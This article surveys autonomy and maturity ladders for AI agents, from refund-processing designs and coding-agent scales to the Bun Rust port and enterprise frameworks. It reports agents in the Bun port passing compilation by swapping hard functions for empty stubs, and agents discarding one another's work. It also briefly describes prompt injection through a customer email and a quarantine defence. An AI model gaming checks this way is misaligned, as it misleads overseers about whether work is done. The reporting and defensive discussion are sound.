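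Errors can also build up. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, that is about 82% for ten steps and 67% for twenty. Real agents can do better if a tool's result reveals a mistake in time to fix it, or worse if an early misunderstanding affects every later step. Fixed chains have the same problem, but their developers know in advance how many steps there are.

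The possible damage depends on what each design lets the model do. In the single-call design, the worst outcome is a bad reply, which could be expensive if it promises money the shop doesn't owe. A tool caller can refund the wrong amount once per email, while a multi-step agent can do it repeatedly. The code-writing agent could refund every order in the database if its program has access to the payment system.

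A developer can limit these losses without changing the level. For example, a refund tool can have a £50 limit that applies whether a router or a multi-step agent calls it. Anthropic suggests giving hard-to-reverse actions their own tools, so that the surrounding software can identify these actions before they run and ask a person to confirm. A dedicated refund tool gives the software an amount and a recipient to check, which is easier than determining from the text of an arbitrary command whether it moves money.

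A dishonest customer could also write instructions to the model in a refund email. *A harness for every task* recommends a "quarantine" for such work, in which agents that read untrusted public content can't take high-privilege actions. One agent would read the email and another would decide on the payment. This makes fraud harder but not impossible, since the agent that reads the email still has to pass information to the one that decides.

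### A payment run and a sealed box

A system at the lowest level of autonomy can still do serious harm. For example, a program might pay refunds every night with nobody watching. Fixed rules calculate and pay each refund, and a model writes the message to the customer. This is a simple processor, the lowest level on Hugging Face's scale, because the model has no effect on the program flow. But if the rules mistake pence for pounds, the program will pay every customer a hundred times too much until somebody checks the account in the morning.

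Feng and colleagues would see a good deal of autonomy here, as in their calculator agent, but the calculator couldn't spend money.

The rating becomes less certain if the model has a small part in the payment:

```
for email in inbox:
    amount = model("How much is the customer owed?", email)
    pay(email.sender, amount)
```

Every email still follows the same path, so the program is a simple processor on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But the model also determines how the payment function runs, which fits their description of a tool call, two levels above a simple processor. A model can therefore control where the money goes even when it doesn't control which steps the program follows.

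If the developer adds a safety check, so that the program pays amounts up to £50 and sends larger ones to a member of staff, the model's answer determines which branch the program takes. Under Hugging Face's wording, a system whose model "controls an if/else switch" is a router, so the check moves the program from zero stars to one even though it makes the program safer. To treat the £50 limit as making the decision and the model as only supplying a number, the scale would need a rule for distinguishing a model that chooses a branch from one that supplies a number used to choose it.

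The second case is a code-writing agent in a sealed test environment. The shop gives it a thousand old refund emails with the names removed and an imitation payment system, but no internet connection. The agent can write and run any program, which puts it at the top of Hugging Face's scale, but it can't pay anybody. As long as the environment stays sealed, the worst it can do is waste computing time and produce a misleading test result. The risk returns if staff copy one of its programs into the live system without reading it.

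Mitchell and colleagues' table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level, which includes the sealed agent. But their text defines full autonomy as running such code "beyond predefined constraints", which the sealed agent does not do.

The difference matters for Hugging Face's own products. The default agent in smolagents writes its actions in Python, and *smolagents 1.25.0* supports several sealed environments in which to run it. A literal reading of the table would put this agent among the systems that Hugging Face's own researchers say nobody should develop. The narrower definition avoids this, but it makes an agent's level depend on its surroundings as well as on the model's control over the program.

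### Does the simplest design still work best?

All three publishers tell developers to give the model no more control than the task needs. Hugging Face illustrates this with a website for surfing trips. If customers only want to search for information or contact the sales team, a search box and a form will do. An agent becomes useful when a customer has forgotten their passport, may arrive two days late, and wants to know whether they can still surf on Tuesday with cancellation insurance. Hugging Face calls the fixed version "100% reliable", which is an overstatement because ordinary code also has bugs, though they are usually repeatable and therefore easier to find.

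Anthropic's 2024 guide recommended the simplest solution possible and said that a single well-prepared model call was usually enough for many applications. This advice partly counters the tendency of some teams, described in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), to choose a design because it sounds sophisticated, whether or not it fits their problem.

Developers are still advised to start with the simplest design, but that is no longer always the lowest one on the ladder. In 2024 Anthropic suggested moving from single model calls to workflows and adding agents only when those fell short. By March 2026 it was telling developers who build with agents to try one agent first, with the steps written into its instructions, and to split the job into a workflow only if the agent couldn't do it reliably. Ou gives similar advice. One agent with a few tools now takes less work to build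 than a chain of specialised calls, even though the model controls more of the program.

The best evidence for the change is an experiment that an engineer at Anthropic described in March 2026. The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once with three agents that planned, built and tested. The three-agent version cost over 20 times as much, but it produced a game that worked, while the characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

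After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the building work into short stages and had the tester run once at the end instead of at every stage. The tester had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model could do well alone, although it still helped with harder ones. These were one engineer's observations on a few projects, but they fit Anthropic's October 2026 advice that using fewer subagents could improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

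Very large jobs are an exception. Anthropic introduced model-written workflows partly because a single agent may lose track of its original instructions or stop early on a long list, for example after 35 of 50 items in a security review. Giving separate agents narrow tasks reduces these problems but often uses more computing. Anthropic says most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

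Even with these improvements, the refund desk has little reason to let a model decide every payment. If the shop refunds unused items returned within thirty days, a few lines of code can apply that policy at almost no cost, and a better model won't apply it more accurately. The model is more useful for reading untidy emails, writing replies and investigating cases the policy doesn't cover. Ou recommends combining the two in this way, with fixed code for clear requirements and a pause for human approval before any action that is hard to undo.

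## Ladders for AI coding, from autocomplete to autonomous engineer

In most of the refund designs, a person wrote the program and a model worked inside it. AI also writes programs, and companies and programmers have published ladders for AI coding since 2023. These ladders usually start with autocomplete, where the AI finishes a line the programmer has begun, and several end with software whose code nobody has read.

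### Sourcegraph's levels of code AI

Sourcegraph, which makes a coding assistant called Cody, presented its ladder at a conference in 2023, according to AI Engineer's page on the event. Sourcegraph's *How we’re thinking about the levels of code AI* takes its inspiration from SAE's driving levels and has six rungs:

- Level 0, no AI assistance: the programmer writes, tests and maintains everything.
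- Level 1, code completion: the AI fills in a line or a function. The programmer still designs the program, writes much of it and checks each completion.
- Level 2, code creation: the AI writes longer blocks or fixes existing code, one operation at a time. The programmer starts each operation and reviews all the code.
- Level 3, supervised automation: the programmer sets an objective that would suit an intern or junior developer, answers questions along the way and reviews the finished change, but not each step.
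- Level 4, full automation: somebody states a goal, as a product manager might to a senior engineer, and nobody has to review the code.
- Level 5, AI-led full autonomy: the AI sets its own goals, much as a company looks for new ways to make a profit.

Sourcegraph says a tool has to achieve each level before it can reach the next, and recommends that buyers use this rule to filter out exaggerated claims. A tool that can't complete a function well, for example, probably can't fix a bug by itself. The rule makes sense for the lower levels, which need increasing amounts of the same skill. But SAE's driving levels don't follow it, since the airport shuttles reached level 4 without first achieving every level below it.

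The step from level 3 to level 4 also combines harder tasks with an end to human review. These changes needn't happen together, since a team might keep reviewing the work of a very good tool or stop reviewing the work of a mediocre one.

### Yegge's eight stages

Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, published eight stages in January 2026 in "Welcome to Gas Town". The post launched Gas Town, his open-source program for coordinating many coding agents. The stages describe how a programmer works, and dsebastien, in *Levels of AI use*, summarises the lower ones in detail:

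- Stage 1: the programmer uses no AI.
- Stage 2: the programmer uses a chatbot or an agent inside the code editor, and the agent asks for permission before it acts.
- Stage 3: the setup is the same, but in "YOLO mode", where the agent no longer asks.
- Stage 4: the programmer watches what the agent is doing and stops reading its output in detail.
- Stage 5: the programmer gives up the editor and works with an agent in the terminal, a window for typed commands.
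- Stages 6 and 7: the programmer runs several agents at once.
- Stage 8: the programmer builds an orchestrator, a program that gives work to the agents and keeps track of it.

Yegge considers stage 5 the turning point, according to O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*. A programmer with nothing to do while an agent works will start another, then another, until six are running and one is always finished and waiting. On this account, people move from stage 5 to stage 6 out of boredom, and the move doesn't require better agents.

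Reaching the top stage doesn't guarantee useful software. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Yegge's admission that he had only used Gas Town to build itself. It had worked well until Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which kept trying to adjust Gas Town instead of doing other work. Yegge wrote that the project had "effectively burned down".

### Shapiro and the dark factory

Dan Shapiro, chief executive of the hardware company Glowforge, published another ladder the same month. According to a passage quoted in *The Five Levels* on werd.io, he had watched dozens of companies try to use AI for programming, and their progress reminded him of the US government's 2013 levels of driving automation. Shapiro refers to five levels, but there are six because he starts from zero.

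| Level | Shapiro's name | What the programmer still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code and accepts or rejects suggestions |
| 1 | Coding intern | Writes the important parts, hands over small chores and reviews them fully |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in a pair with the AI and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, while the AI writes most of it |
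| 4 | Engineering team | Works out a specification with the AI, then manages the agents that build it |
| 5 | Dark factory | Sets goals and improves the process, but doesn't read the code |

The last level is named after a factory run by robots, which can work with the lights off. Shapiro knew a handful of people who worked at level 5, all in teams of fewer than five.

In *The Five Levels*, Willison (2026) describes talking to one such team, at the security company StrongDM, and seeing a demonstration. Nobody on the team ever looked at the code the AI wrote. The agents put much of their effort into tests, demonstrations and simulations of other systems, and people designed the process for proving that the software worked. The results looked convincing to Willison, and some of the team had more than 20 years' experience of building highly reliable systems. However, a demonstration is weak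 evidence that such software will keep working well for years.

Shapiro and Sourcegraph define level 5 differently. Shapiro's level 5, the dark factory, builds what people ask for, so it is closer to Sourcegraph's level 4. An AI at Sourcegraph's level 5 would also decide what to build.

*Embracing AI-assisted software product development as an individual, a team, an organization* (2026), an article on the Scrum.org website, reports no known study of how many teams work at each of Shapiro's levels. Its estimate for February 2026, based on impression, is that most teams were at level 2 or below and fewer than 1% had reached level 5. The article describes a level 4 programmer as leaving the agents to work for 12 hours or more. Those hours are the agents' running time, whereas tests of task length usually measure how long the same work would take a person.

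### How far one agent goes, and how many there are

By mid-2026, readers disagreed about what Yegge's stages measured. Adi (2026), in *The 8 Stages of AI Coding*, wrote that the ladder was about how many agents a person runs and how they fit together, not about trust. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, took it mainly as a measure of trust in a single agent. Each reading fits part of the ladder, since a programmer trusts the agent more at stage 3 than at stage 2 and runs more agents at stage 6 than at stage 5.

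Osmani objects that almost every debate about autonomy in coding merges these two questions. He gives each its own axis:

| Axis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The agent suggests actions and waits | The agent works on a set task and reports back with evidence, so the programmer can steer | The agent pursues a goal, tries other approaches when it gets stuck and returns evidence of the result |
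| Orchestration | One agent | Several agents, each with its own copy of the files | Software turns a list of jobs into continuous work, and the programmer steps in when something fails |

His "agency" is close to the autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe through user roles, and has little to do with which tools an agent has.

A programmer who leaves a single agent overnight to make a web page load faster has high agency and low orchestration. One who runs five agents but approves every command has low agency and middling orchestration. Neither is simply ahead of the other, and each needs a different skill. The first has to define success precisely enough for an agent to test for it, while the second has to divide up the work and keep track of it.

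Osmani then combines the axes into a single ladder after all, with six levels in three eras. In the first era the programmer steers, in the second an agent takes charge of a task or goal, and in the third the programmer manages many agents.

| Level | What the agents do | What the programmer still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Assist | Suggest code or discuss a change | Decides on every suggestion |
| 1: Supervised action | Edit files and run commands | Approves anything consequential |
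| 2: Scoped task delegation | Finish a bounded task and supply evidence, such as passing tests | Defines "done" and stays near enough to interrupt |
| 3: Goal-driven autonomy | Plan, act and test in a loop until they meet a condition | Chooses a condition that software can measure |
| 4: Parallel delegation | Work at the same time on separate parts | Divides the work so that the parts don't overlap |
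| 5: Managed-by-exception orchestration | Pick up new jobs, assign them, check them and retry failures | Sets the policies and handles what the agents pass up |

The stack is easier to remember than the axes, but it brings back the original problem. The programmer who closely supervises five agents is at level 1 by approvals but level 4 by number of agents. Osmani's advice to move up one axis at a time only works if people keep the axes separate.

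There is also some evidence that people don't simply supervise less as they gain experience. Osmani recalls an Anthropic study in which experienced Claude Code users, with around 750 sessions each, were more likely than newcomers to approve actions automatically, but also more likely to interrupt. In a broader analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made roughly 80% of the execution decisions.

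Osmani wants programmers to choose a level by considering how quickly they would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it and what would prove the work correct. If a team would notice slowly, struggle to undo the damage and rely on the agent's own summary, he says the system doesn't have high autonomy. This departs from the usual meaning of "autonomy", since such an agent may well be running without anyone's involvement, even though it shouldn't be.

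He also recommends writing a contract before each run that states the goal and non-goals, the scope, the agent's tools and permissions, when it must stop, what evidence it must supply, whom it should turn to, and how much time and money it may spend. Work on a payment system with strong tests and easy rollback can then justify more autonomy than a documentation job with no agreed source of facts.

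Osmani warns against four bad habits:

- Autonomy as status: people treat a high level as an achievement and run agents with less checking than the work needs.
- Permission laundering: people get tired of approving requests and give the agent far too much access.
- Summary substitution: people read the agent's account of its work and skip the work itself.
- Fleet cosplay: dozens of agents run in parallel while a person coordinates all of them by hand.

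Programmers can check whether they have been choosing the right level of autonomy by reviewing their last ten tasks with an agent and noting, for each one, the level, the risk, the evidence and any work they had to redo.

### PostHog's two questions

PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use products, has a four-level ladder. Jina Yoon's *How much can you delegate to agents?* (July 2026) derives the levels solely from whether an agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. Three of the tasks below come from PostHog projects, and the fourth is one of its examples of routine work.

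| Task | Easy to check? | Cheap to undo? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change how feature flags (switches that turn features on for chosen users) pick their users | No. The code relied on an old assumption that no text search could find | No. The change affected customers' live flags | 0: Agent as assistant |
| Make a piece of code easier to read | No. It takes human judgement | Yes. The change stays a draft until a person accepts it | 1: Human-in-the-loop |
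| Rewrite the parser that interprets database queries | Yes. An automated check could tell whether its output was right | No. Every query at PostHog depends on it | 2: Agent delegation |
| Update an outside library to a newer version | Yes. The existing tests can catch most problems | Yes. The programmer can restore the old version | 3: Self-driving mode |

The level is an upper limit, and programmers can change it by changing the task or the safeguards. The engineer who worked on the feature flags did the risky central part by hand, then let agents port the new logic to the JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Flutter versions. The engineer who rewrote the parser barely read the code. Instead, the new parser first ran in "shadow mode", processing real queries without affecting what users saw, and PostHog then switched to it in stages. With enough safeguards of this kind, a mistake does little harm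 and the task approaches level 3.

The two yes-or-no answers establish only that level 0 is the lowest and level 3 the highest, so PostHog had to choose the order of the middle levels. It ranks tasks that are hard to check but easy to undo below tasks that are easy to check but hard to undo, because a person has to judge the result each time when a task is hard to check, whereas tests can do most of the checking when it is easy.

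Better models indirectly allow more autonomy, so PostHog overstates its case when it says the right amount has nothing to do with the model. In the same guide, PostHog expects better models to check more of the work that now needs human judgement, which would move tasks from level 1 to level 3.

PostHog sells a "self-driving" product in which agents look for problems and draft fixes, but its *Self-driving FAQ* says nothing reaches production until a person clicks "merge", which adds the change to the main version of the code.

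### Who may start a task?

The academic counterpart is a scale from AL0 to AL4 by researchers at two Finnish universities. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, propose it in what they call a vision paper. A metamodel is a template for describing how a team works, with places for the people, AI agents, tasks, documents and rules. Each agent's level depends on four kinds of authority:

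| Level | Carry out a task | Split it up | Start new tasks | Change who works with whom and how | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0: Passive tool | No | No | No | No | Decides everything |
| AL1: Suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No | Confirms before anyone uses the output |
| AL2: Delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the context |
| AL3: Proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Approves critical decisions |
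| AL4: Autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversees |

Authority here means permission, not capability.

Hasan and colleagues write the level as a function:

AutonomyLevel = *f*(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

The collaboration pattern covers how the team divides its work and makes decisions. The formula lists what the level depends on, which means an agent has no fixed level. It doesn't give a way to calculate the level, because the details of *f* are left to later work.

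Their example is a tool for deciding what a new program should do, in which AI agents play a product owner, a developer and a tester. While the product owner writes the requirements, the other two only send suggestions, so they are at AL1. When the team ranks the requirements by importance, each agent's own rankings count towards the result, so the same developer and tester are then at AL2.

Four yes-or-no permissions can combine in 16 ways, but the scale uses only four of those combinations. It leaves out a very common one: a programmer who asks an agent to fix a single bug usually lets it split the job into steps, but not start other jobs. The agent then has too much authority for AL2 and too little for AL3, if AL3 is strictly defined as starting a task without any outside trigger. Hasan and colleagues describe AL3 more loosely as starting sub-tasks within the assigned work, and the agent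 would qualify under that description. They haven't yet tested the scale on a range of real projects.

### The tool, the task or the programmer

These ladders don't all rate the same thing. Sourcegraph rates the tool, PostHog rates the task, and Yegge rates the programmer's habits. Shapiro in effect rates habits too, though his "intern" and "junior developer" are names for the AI. Osmani's levels describe how a person and agents share a particular piece of work, and Hasan and colleagues rate one agent's permissions in one situation.

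A programmer can therefore have a different number on each of the three scales. For example, a programmer using a tool at Sourcegraph's level 3 might work at Yegge's stage 2, approving every action, because the task is at PostHog's level 0. A manager who told this programmer to "get to stage 6" would be asking for habits that are unsafe for this task.

Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, argues that Shapiro's levels apply to the repository, meaning a project's collected code and tests, rather than to the developer or the model. If he is right, a programmer who moves from a well-tested project to a neglected one immediately drops a level or two. This fits PostHog's reasoning better than it fits Shapiro's own account of companies moving up from tier to tier.

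### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from releasing memory too early, twice or never, mistakes that Rust's compiler and automatic clean-up largely prevent. In May 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

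Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so he has a conflict of interest, but parts of his account are easy to check. In July, Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which supported Sumner's statement that the Rust version was already in use.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth fixed them. When he extended this to all the files, the agents were interfering with one another within about two minutes, because some ran commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes in the files they shared. He had Claude forbid those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project. Up to 64 agents worked at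 once.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude change the process when something went wrong. At one point the agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

Before merging, Sumner waited for Bun's whole test suite to pass on all six platforms. The suite has over a million individual checks on some systems. He made sure that the tests were running, tried some commands himself and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

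| Ladder | Where the port belongs | What the level leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcegraph | Level 3 by the amount of review, level 4 by difficulty | The number of agents, and their reviews of one another |
| Yegge | Stage 8, or just short of it | How Sumner checked the result |
| Shapiro | Level 4 | Days of monitoring and repairs to the process |
| Osmani | High agency and fairly high orchestration; level 4 with parts of level 5 | How much of the coordination was automatic |
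| PostHog | Level 2, or level 3 before the merge | The 64 agents and the work of managing them |
| Hasan and colleagues | Roughly AL1 to AL3, depending on the agent | Whether the translation was correct |

Sumner doesn't quite fit Yegge's top stage because he used Claude Code's workflows as his orchestrator instead of building one. He also kept reading code, which Yegge thinks programmers should stop doing long before that stage.

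The port had the specification and the team of agents that define level 4 on Shapiro's ladder. Sumner's reading means it does not count as a dark factory, but he hardly fit the level 4 description of a manager who leaves for 12 hours and comes back to check the tests.

Osmani's level 5 would require the agents to pick up new jobs themselves and call on a person only for exceptions, whereas Sumner started the workflows and watched them closely. The early collisions are a good example of the trouble Osmani expects at level 4, when agents work on overlapping parts. They also count against PostHog's claim, in a footnote, that the number of agents isn't a factor in setting the level and that scale needs no separate attention if each task has the right amount of autonomy. Translating one file was easy to check and undo, but doing it many times at once in the same place caused the collisions.

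The port's level on PostHog's ladder changed as the work progressed. The port was easy to check throughout because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and work whatever language Bun itself is written in. Until the merge, Sumner could have discarded the port entirely. By mid-June, the Rust version was running on Claude Code users' computers, where a serious mistake would have done much more harm.

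Even this unusually thorough test suite missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning behavior that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed. One came from a check that Rust leaves out of the finished program to save time. The agents had copied a necessary step into the check, so Rust left that step out too. That made a feature that refreshes web pages during development sometimes fail in the finished program, though it worked in the debugging version.

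The agents were at different levels on the AL scale. Those that translated files as instructed were at AL2. A Claude that wrote a workflow to divide the job among other agents was closer to AL3. The reviewers resembled AL1 because they only made suggestions, except that another agent applied them without waiting for a person to confirm them.

None of the six ladders accounts for how well the programmer knows the code. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and already translated a large program from one language to another by hand. A newcomer with the same agents and tests would be rated at the same levels, but might not have noticed the empty functions.

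## Enterprise maturity models from consultancies and cloud vendors

The coding ladders rate a tool, a task or a programmer's habits, whereas an enterprise maturity model is supposed to rate a whole company, including its data, rules and staff. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, treats a company's maturity and a system's autonomy as separate but complementary. Maturity is whether the company has the policies, skills and tools to manage AI securely, and it determines which systems the company can safely run.

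Many vendors and consultancies put the two on one ladder. Others publish a "maturity" scale that only ranks agents.

### One ladder for the company and its agents

Salesforce sells customer-management software and Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Its Agentic Maturity Model, introduced in 2025, runs from Level 0 to Level 4:

| Level | What the agents do | Example | Some steps to the next level |
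|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Chatbots and co-pilots | Follow fixed rules | Answer common questions | Find tasks that rigid rules handle badly; start with one clean source of data |
| 1: Information retrieval | Find information and recommend actions | Suggest the next step on a support ticket | Let agents act; set up testing and monitoring |
| 2: Simple orchestration | Do simple tasks in one area | Schedule meetings and send follow-up emails | Give each agent only the access it needs; connect more systems |
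| 3: Complex orchestration | Run workflows across departments | Manage sales using customer, support and finance records | Build a shared channel for agents; add layers of human and AI supervision |
| 4: Multi-agent orchestration | Work with agents from other systems | Process orders and manage stock together | None |

Salesforce's levels describe agents, but the company must carry out most of the steps for reaching the next level. Suppose an insurer has forty agents that answer questions about policies and one that handles claims across three departments. Its most advanced agent is at Level 3 and its typical agent is at Level 1, and Salesforce's announcement gives no rule for deciding which level applies to the company.

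Chief Executive's *Salesforce Maturity Model*, which explains the scheme to business leaders, applies the levels to both agents and companies, referring to "a Level 2 agent" and then, within two paragraphs, to "companies at Level 2 maturity." MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sorts agents by complexity and offers companies the same levels to assess themselves.

The consultancy Bain (2025) described four very similar levels as a progression of "capabilities", and elsewhere presents nearly the same list as levels of "agentic AI maturity". Both lists rank agents. They don't measure a company's maturity, because a company could buy a Level 4 product without having anyone who knows how to supervise it.

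### Microsoft's five pillars

Microsoft's model rates the organisation on five levels, numbered 100 to 500, with a separate rating for each of five "pillars", such as strategy, technology and culture. Microsoft's *Operationalizing Agents at Scale, The Agentic COE Playbook* describes a company at level 100 as having no AI strategy, governance or training. At level 200, it has early policies and pilots that improve single steps of a workflow. At level 300, it has an executive sponsor and documented governance, and people work alongside agents in priority areas. At level 400, agents coordinate work across several systems. The overview page, *Agentic AI adoption maturity model*, describes level 500 as an "agent-first enterprise".

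Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* tells companies not to combine the pillars into one score, because a good average can hide a serious gap. A company might have excellent security but not know who is responsible for its agents. Separate scores are also more useful than an overall rating such as "level 2" because a company can use them to choose specific improvements. To move from 200 to 300 on organisational readiness, for example, it could decide who owns each agent and how it chooses between proposals for new ones.

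Microsoft's *Pillar 5* is not vendor-neutral at its lowest level, where it recommends early exploration with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### AWS rates systems and Gartner rates the market

The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rates individual systems on a scale of four "scopes", which it explains with an assistant that arranges meetings. At Scope 1 the assistant finds times when everyone is free but can't book anything. At Scope 2 it proposes a time and waits for approval before sending the invitations. At Scope 3 a person asks for a meeting and the assistant books it without further approval. At Scope 4 it reads in a meeting's notes that people agreed to meet again the following week, and books that meeting without being asked.

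AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, an update for public bodies and regulated companies, adds a test that places a system at Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific change. A company sorts its systems by scope rather than trying to climb the scale, then checks its controls in six areas, including identity, memory and logging. AWS offers no survey to support the scopes, and it recommends its own services for many of the controls.

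Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, has published a scale of a different kind. In August of that year, Gartner (2025) set out five stages for the business software market, each with a date:

- By the end of 2025, most business applications have an AI assistant.
- By 2026, up to 40% include agents for specific tasks.
- By 2027, a third of agent projects combine agents with different skills.
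- By 2028, networks of agents work across applications.
- By 2029, at least half of knowledge workers learn to work with, manage or create agents.

The announcement cites no survey for these forecasts, but Gartner told executives at software companies that they had three to six months to set a strategy or risk falling behind.

Nine months later, Gartner (2026) published four levels for individual agents: observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. It warned companies against applying the same controls to all of them. Too many restrictions on a simple agent slow work and encourage staff to build their own tools outside the rules, while too few on an autonomous agent create security risks. Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they found only after something went wrong. This is another forecast,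 but it implies that moving an agent down a level can be the right decision.

### What the surveys measure

Publishers often support their models with surveys. Salesforce updated its guide for companies, *Become an Agentic Enterprise* (2025), with new survey results in 2026. Microsoft's *The Agent Readiness Framework* reports a survey on agent readiness, and Gartner (2025) surveyed IT leaders about their plans.

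The consultancy McKinsey surveyed companies on how well they govern AI. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) rates them on four levels, from basic responsible AI practices to a comprehensive programme.

| Survey | Who answered | Main result | Companies at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, 2026 | More than 2,000 people who make decisions about agents | 30% had fully deployed agents, 47% were running pilots and 23% were planning or shopping around | Not given, though Salesforce says "many" Agentforce customers are well into Level 3 |
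| Microsoft, September 2025 | 500 decision-makers and influencers at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $1 billion in revenue | Companies with higher readiness reported scaling AI faster ("2.5x") | Four groups instead of levels |
| Gartner, May and June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 employees | 75% were piloting or deploying some form of agent or had already done so; 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones | Not given by stage |
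| McKinsey, December 2025 and January 2026 | People responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | Average maturity of 2.3, up from 2.0 in 2025 | About a third at level 3 or above in governing agents |

Microsoft's survey can't show how many companies are mature in absolute terms. Microsoft calls a company an "Achiever" if it is at or above the 70th percentile on both strategy and execution, so at most about 30% can qualify, however mature companies are overall. The "2.5x" figure is also weak evidence that readiness makes companies faster. The same respondents reported both readiness and speed, and an optimistic manager may overstate both. Microsoft warns readers about this kind of bias. It also combined the 25 answers into an overall readiness score, although its guidance tells companies not to reduce their maturity to a single number.

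McKinsey averages the levels as if they were equally spaced, which their ranking doesn't justify. The 2026 edition also added a fifth area, the governance of agents, so its average of 2.3 may not be comparable with the earlier 2.0. Companies that made someone clearly responsible for responsible AI averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those that didn't. This large gap may be partly circular, because clear responsibility is itself a sign of good governance.

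The surveys are more consistent on how rarely companies let agents work unsupervised. Salesforce found that 99% of organisations that had deployed agents kept human oversight. In its own example of Level 4, the top of its scale, agents negotiate prices and fulfil orders "without human intervention". People could still monitor such agents from a distance, but this is far from how most companies use agents.

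### What an agent can do and what it may do

A company that has built an agent also needs to decide how much to let it do. ExxonMobil's framework, *Separating Capability from Permission*, rates the agent's capability from C1 to C5 and its allowed autonomy from A1 to A5.

| Rank | What the agent can do (C) | Comparable role | What the company lets it do (A) | What people do at this A level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
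| 1 | Return a result when called | Tool | One limited task at a time, on request | Carry out the work by calling the agent |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Adviser | Recommend actions | Decide and act |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a set task | Junior operator | Carry out a workflow under supervision | Watch, approve and reverse actions |
| 4 | Turn a goal into steps and complete open-ended work | Senior operator | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, handle exceptions |
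| 5 | Run whole operations, monitor them and adapt | Plant manager | Make operating decisions under written policies | Write the policies |

The C number only sets the maximum A number, so a C3 agent at A3 may have more freedom than a C4 agent at A2.

At A3, every action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other limit on the harm it can do. At A4, nobody approves the steps, and some of them may be irreversible. The most likely cause of failure also changes, from an agent carrying out an action nobody wanted at A3 to an agent faithfully following a badly chosen goal or limit at A4.

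ExxonMobil gives two examples from its own work. One system repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its agents is C3, but together they find a gap, work out its cause and start a repair, so the whole system is C4. A bad repair could corrupt data in other systems, so ExxonMobil runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, where it can only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

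The company can later change either permission without re-rating the system's capability. For instance, if the data team gets better at reversing repairs, the company can revisit the A level and keep the C4 rating.

These examples show that a company can use the procedure, but not that it prevents accidents. The C levels also describe types of ability and cover little about reliability, so an agent that plans well but gets one answer in fifty wrong can still be C4.

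### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer builds an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. When a manager asks it to clear this month's invoices, it compares each one with the order and the delivery record, investigates discrepancies, emails suppliers, updates the accounts and pays.

The agent turns a broad goal into steps and coordinates several tools, so it is C4. It isn't C5 because it can't monitor and adapt a whole finance operation over a long period. The highest permission the company can consider is therefore A4.

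At A4, the finance director would set a budget and a list of suppliers, and the agent would pay them without asking. Suppose it handles 2,000 invoices a month, averaging £1,500 each, and sends one payment in 500 to the wrong account. That is four payments, or £6,000 a month, and the company may never recover the money. The reviewers decide this risk is too high.

They then consider A3, where the agent can update the accounts by itself but needs a clerk's approval for each payment, because the clerk can correct a wrong entry later. If the clerk catches three of the four mistakes, the expected loss falls to £1,500 a month and the reviewers may accept it. But 2,000 payments a month is about 100 per working day, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous requests. If the clerk is no more attentive than they were, the company should improve the checks or drop to A2, where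 the agent recommends payments and the clerk makes them.

Gartner (2026) advises finance chiefs to start with a smaller project whose errors are visible and reversible, in a test environment that can't affect the real accounts. It recommends settling the agent's data access, permitted actions and human review before anyone builds it. It also recommends judging the pilot by whether the controls work and whether staff can reconstruct each run, not just by autonomy or money saved. For the manufacturer, the first project might be an agent that matches invoices to orders but can't pay the invoices.

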